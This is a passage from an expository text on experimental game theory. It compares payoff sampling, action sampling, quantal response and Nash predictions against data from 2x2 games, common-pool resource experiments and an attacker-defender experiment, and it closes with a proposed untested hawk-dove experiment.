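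Selten and Chmura chose the sample sizes that fit best over all 12 games, which were seven observations for action sampling and six payoffs per action for payoff sampling. Seven was also their original guess for action sampling, based on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller on the limits of short-term memory.

They compared these two theories with Nash equilibrium and two others. In a quantal response equilibrium, people know the true shares but choose imprecisely, with probabilities given by the logit rule. In an impulse balance equilibrium, people feel a push towards the action that would have paid more in the last round. The push is proportional to the payoff they missed, with losses counted double, and the pushes in the two directions cancel on average. The original ranking, from best to worst, was impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash.

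Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and corrected computational errors. Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst of the five theories, but the other four did about equally well, so the original ranking did not hold.

In the first game, the originally published quantal response prediction corresponds to a response strength s of about 8.7 in the logit rule, which implies that players make almost no errors. *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) gives a corrected estimate of 1.05.

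| Theory, first game | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Quantal response, as first published | 7.0% | 88.2% |
| Quantal response, s = 1.05 | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Action sampling, 7 observations | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Payoff sampling, 6 payoffs per action | 7.1% | 64.5% |
| Observed | 7.9% | 69.0% |

After the correction, people who remember seven opponents, people who compare six payoffs per action, and people who know everything but choose carelessly all produce nearly the same shares. The measured shares therefore can't show which kind of people took part, but they do rule out exact equilibrium play.

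Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in a reply also called *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four theories are equally good. In a new test over all 108 groups, payoff sampling fit better than quantal response at the 5 percent significance level, and action sampling did at the 10 percent level. Quantal response did not fit significantly better than impulse balance or either sampling theory in any comparison. Impulse balance and the two sampling theories did not differ overall.

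According to the reply, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree had also fitted the theories to some smaller data sets from other experiments. Across their fits, the best sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling. If the sample size measured how much people remember, it should not change this much between simple games with similar participants. Selten and colleagues reasonably object that one of the additional data sets had only eight groups. But the response strength in the quantal response theory was just as unstable, with estimates from 0 to 3.62.

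The experiment also tests payoff sampling more sharply, because its games came in pairs. The second game in each pair added a fixed bonus to player 1's payoff whenever player 2 chose right, and the same bonus to player 2's payoff whenever player 1 chose up. Neither player can influence their own bonus, so Nash equilibrium, quantal response and action sampling predict no change in play. Payoff sampling predicts a change, just as a bonus for meeting a hawk shifts its resting point in hawk-dove.

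In the first pair, payoff sampling predicts that left rises from 64.5 to 69.1 percent, but it fell from 69.0 to 56.4 percent. The predictions fit the second pair well. Up was predicted to rise from 18.4 to 22.2 percent and rose from 21.7 to 25.0 percent, while left was predicted to rise from 56.9 to 60.1 percent and rose from 52.7 to 58.6 percent. Over all six pairs, the observed shares of up and left moved in the predicted direction in 8 of 12 cases, where guessing would get 6 right on average. This is weak support at best, because many of the predicted changes are smaller than one percentage point and only six groups played each game with a bonus.

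### Dominated choices in shared-resource games

Payoff sampling can also keep dominated actions in use. Cárdenas and colleagues looked for this pattern in two older experiments on shared resources such as fisheries.

In the simpler one, 230 students in groups of five each chose how much to extract, from 1 to 8 units, in ten rounds. A student who extracts x units while the group extracts X earns

60x − 2.5x² + 20(40 − X).

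Extracting 8 earns a player the most whatever the others do, but each player earns 320 if everyone extracts 8, compared with 757.5 if everyone extracts 1. Students had a payoff table and learned the group's total after each round. Only 19 percent of choices were 8. The average choice was 5.2 in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five, and the spread of choices within groups didn't shrink either.

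The theory was payoff sampling with k = 1, which has no adjustable parameter. A learner who tries 8 when all four opponents extract 8 earns 320. A learner who tries 7 earns 337.5 if one opponent also extracts 7. With four opponents and seven alternatives to try, such meetings happen often enough to make universal extraction of 8 unstable, as in the three-person prisoner's dilemma. The population moves to a mixture of all eight actions.

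| Units extracted | Observed | Payoff sampling, k = 1 | Quantal response, fitted to this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| 6 | 15.8% | 18.5% | 15.9% |
| 7 | 14.7% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| 8 | 18.9% | 23.8% | 17.3% |

Payoff sampling predicts a distribution with the right shape but too few low choices. Quantal response fits better, as expected, because its parameter could be adjusted to fit the data and small deviations from 8 lower the payoff only slightly. Extracting 7 instead of 8 lowers it by 2.5 points, while extracting 1 lowers it by 122.5. Action sampling fails completely because it predicts that everyone extracts 8, the best reply to any sample.

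The other experiment had 56 participants in groups of eight, who could each invest between 0 and 10 tokens in a shared resource. In equilibrium each invests 8. Payoff sampling did about as well as a quantal response model fitted to this game alone, with squared errors of 0.0105 and 0.0091. But when quantal response has to use the same parameter in both games, its combined error is 0.0784, against 0.0216 for payoff sampling. Its best-fitting parameters for the two games are 0.09 and 18.2, and Cárdenas and colleagues argue that a two-hundredfold difference can't reflect how rational the participants were.

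That argument is weaker than it looks, because the parameter multiplies payoffs and so depends on their units. Each player earns 320 in the equilibrium of the first game and 0.66 in that of the second. Multiplying each parameter by the corresponding payoff gives about 29 and 12, a ratio of 2.4. Payoff sampling with k = 1 has the advantage of not depending on units, since it responds only to which payoff is higher. But requiring the same parameter in both games penalises quantal response for the experimenters' choice of units. Even with that requirement, a test that treats each group as one observation finds no difference between the two theories over both experiments. Quantal response fits significantly better in the first and payoff sampling in the second.

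Participants also probably did not literally sample in the way the theory describes. The second experiment offered 11 actions and lasted ten rounds, so nobody could have tried every action. The median participant tried four different actions in that experiment and six of the eight in the first. Most people kept changing their choice instead of testing every action and then settling on one.

Cárdenas and colleagues also ran the first experiment with villagers who manage shared resources in daily life. Villagers chose the efficient level of 1 unit 12 percent of the time, more than twice as often as students, and a third of them never chose 8. Both theories predicted the villagers' choices much less accurately, with errors of 0.0473 for payoff sampling and 0.0145 for quantal response using the students' parameter. The researchers think norms of restraint are the likelier explanation, and such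 norms may have influenced the students as well.

### Worse choices with payoffs in view

People also choose worse options when they have no need to sample. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, split 120 people into six sessions of ten attackers and ten defenders. Attackers chose which of two targets to attack, and defenders chose which to defend. As in matching pennies, attackers wanted to hit the undefended target and defenders wanted to guard the one under attack. In some sessions, people also earned more by choosing the same target as others on their own side. Each session had eight 40-second periods, and people could change their choice, or the odds of choosing each target, at any time. The screen showed what each target was currently paying.

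Participants switched to the better target more often than to the worse one, but Arigapudi and colleagues put the share of switches to the worse one at 10 to 20 percent. They point out that this design strongly favours rules under which people always move towards the higher payoff. Stephenson estimates the noise in the logit rule at η = 0.6, with payoffs in dollars per minute. If one target pays a dollar a minute more than the other, a reviser with this much noise picks the worse one 16 percent of the time.

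The noise explains a result that rules without errors miss. Let C be the reward for matching one's own side. Under the logit rule, with each person revising once per unit of time, small disturbances from the equal split change at the rate

C/(2η) − 1.

Without noise, any positive C makes the equal split unstable. With η = 0.6, it is unstable only if C is above 1.2. Stephenson used C values of 0, 0.2 and 2.4. The average distance from the equal split was 0.067, 0.071 and 0.226 respectively, so a small reward for matching made no visible difference and a large one produced wide cycles. In all three cases play circled the equilibrium, mostly in one direction.

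An experiment in which some people pick a worse action is therefore weak evidence of sampling. Sampling errors would cause such choices, but so would inattention, curiosity or a misclick, and only the last three can explain Stephenson's results.

### An experiment that appears to be missing

To test whether people learn from small samples, an experimenter would have to vary what players see while keeping the game the same. The two-population hawk-dove game suits this test because the theories predict different kinds of outcome there, not just slightly different shares. With the payoffs from the California experiment, payoff samplers who try each action twice should settle at 58 percent hawks in both groups and earn about 6 points each. Well-informed players should split into hawks who earn 15 points and doves who earn 3.

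Arigapudi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment but letting each participant observe only their own opponent, not the whole opposing group. They expect both groups to move to a symmetric mixture for suitable payoffs, in particular when g is not too far from 1. However, participants who know the payoff table and watch their opponents are action samplers, and two populations of action samplers with equal samples of two or more still split into hawks and doves. Hiding the table, so that participants learn only from what they earn, would bring them closer to payoff sampling. Participants would also collect more observations with each round, so an experimenter who wants to control k would do better to give each newcomer a fixed number of past payoffs for each action and ask for a single choice.

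No published experiment appears to have done either of these things with two populations, so the prediction that small samples keep both sides at a mixture appears untested.
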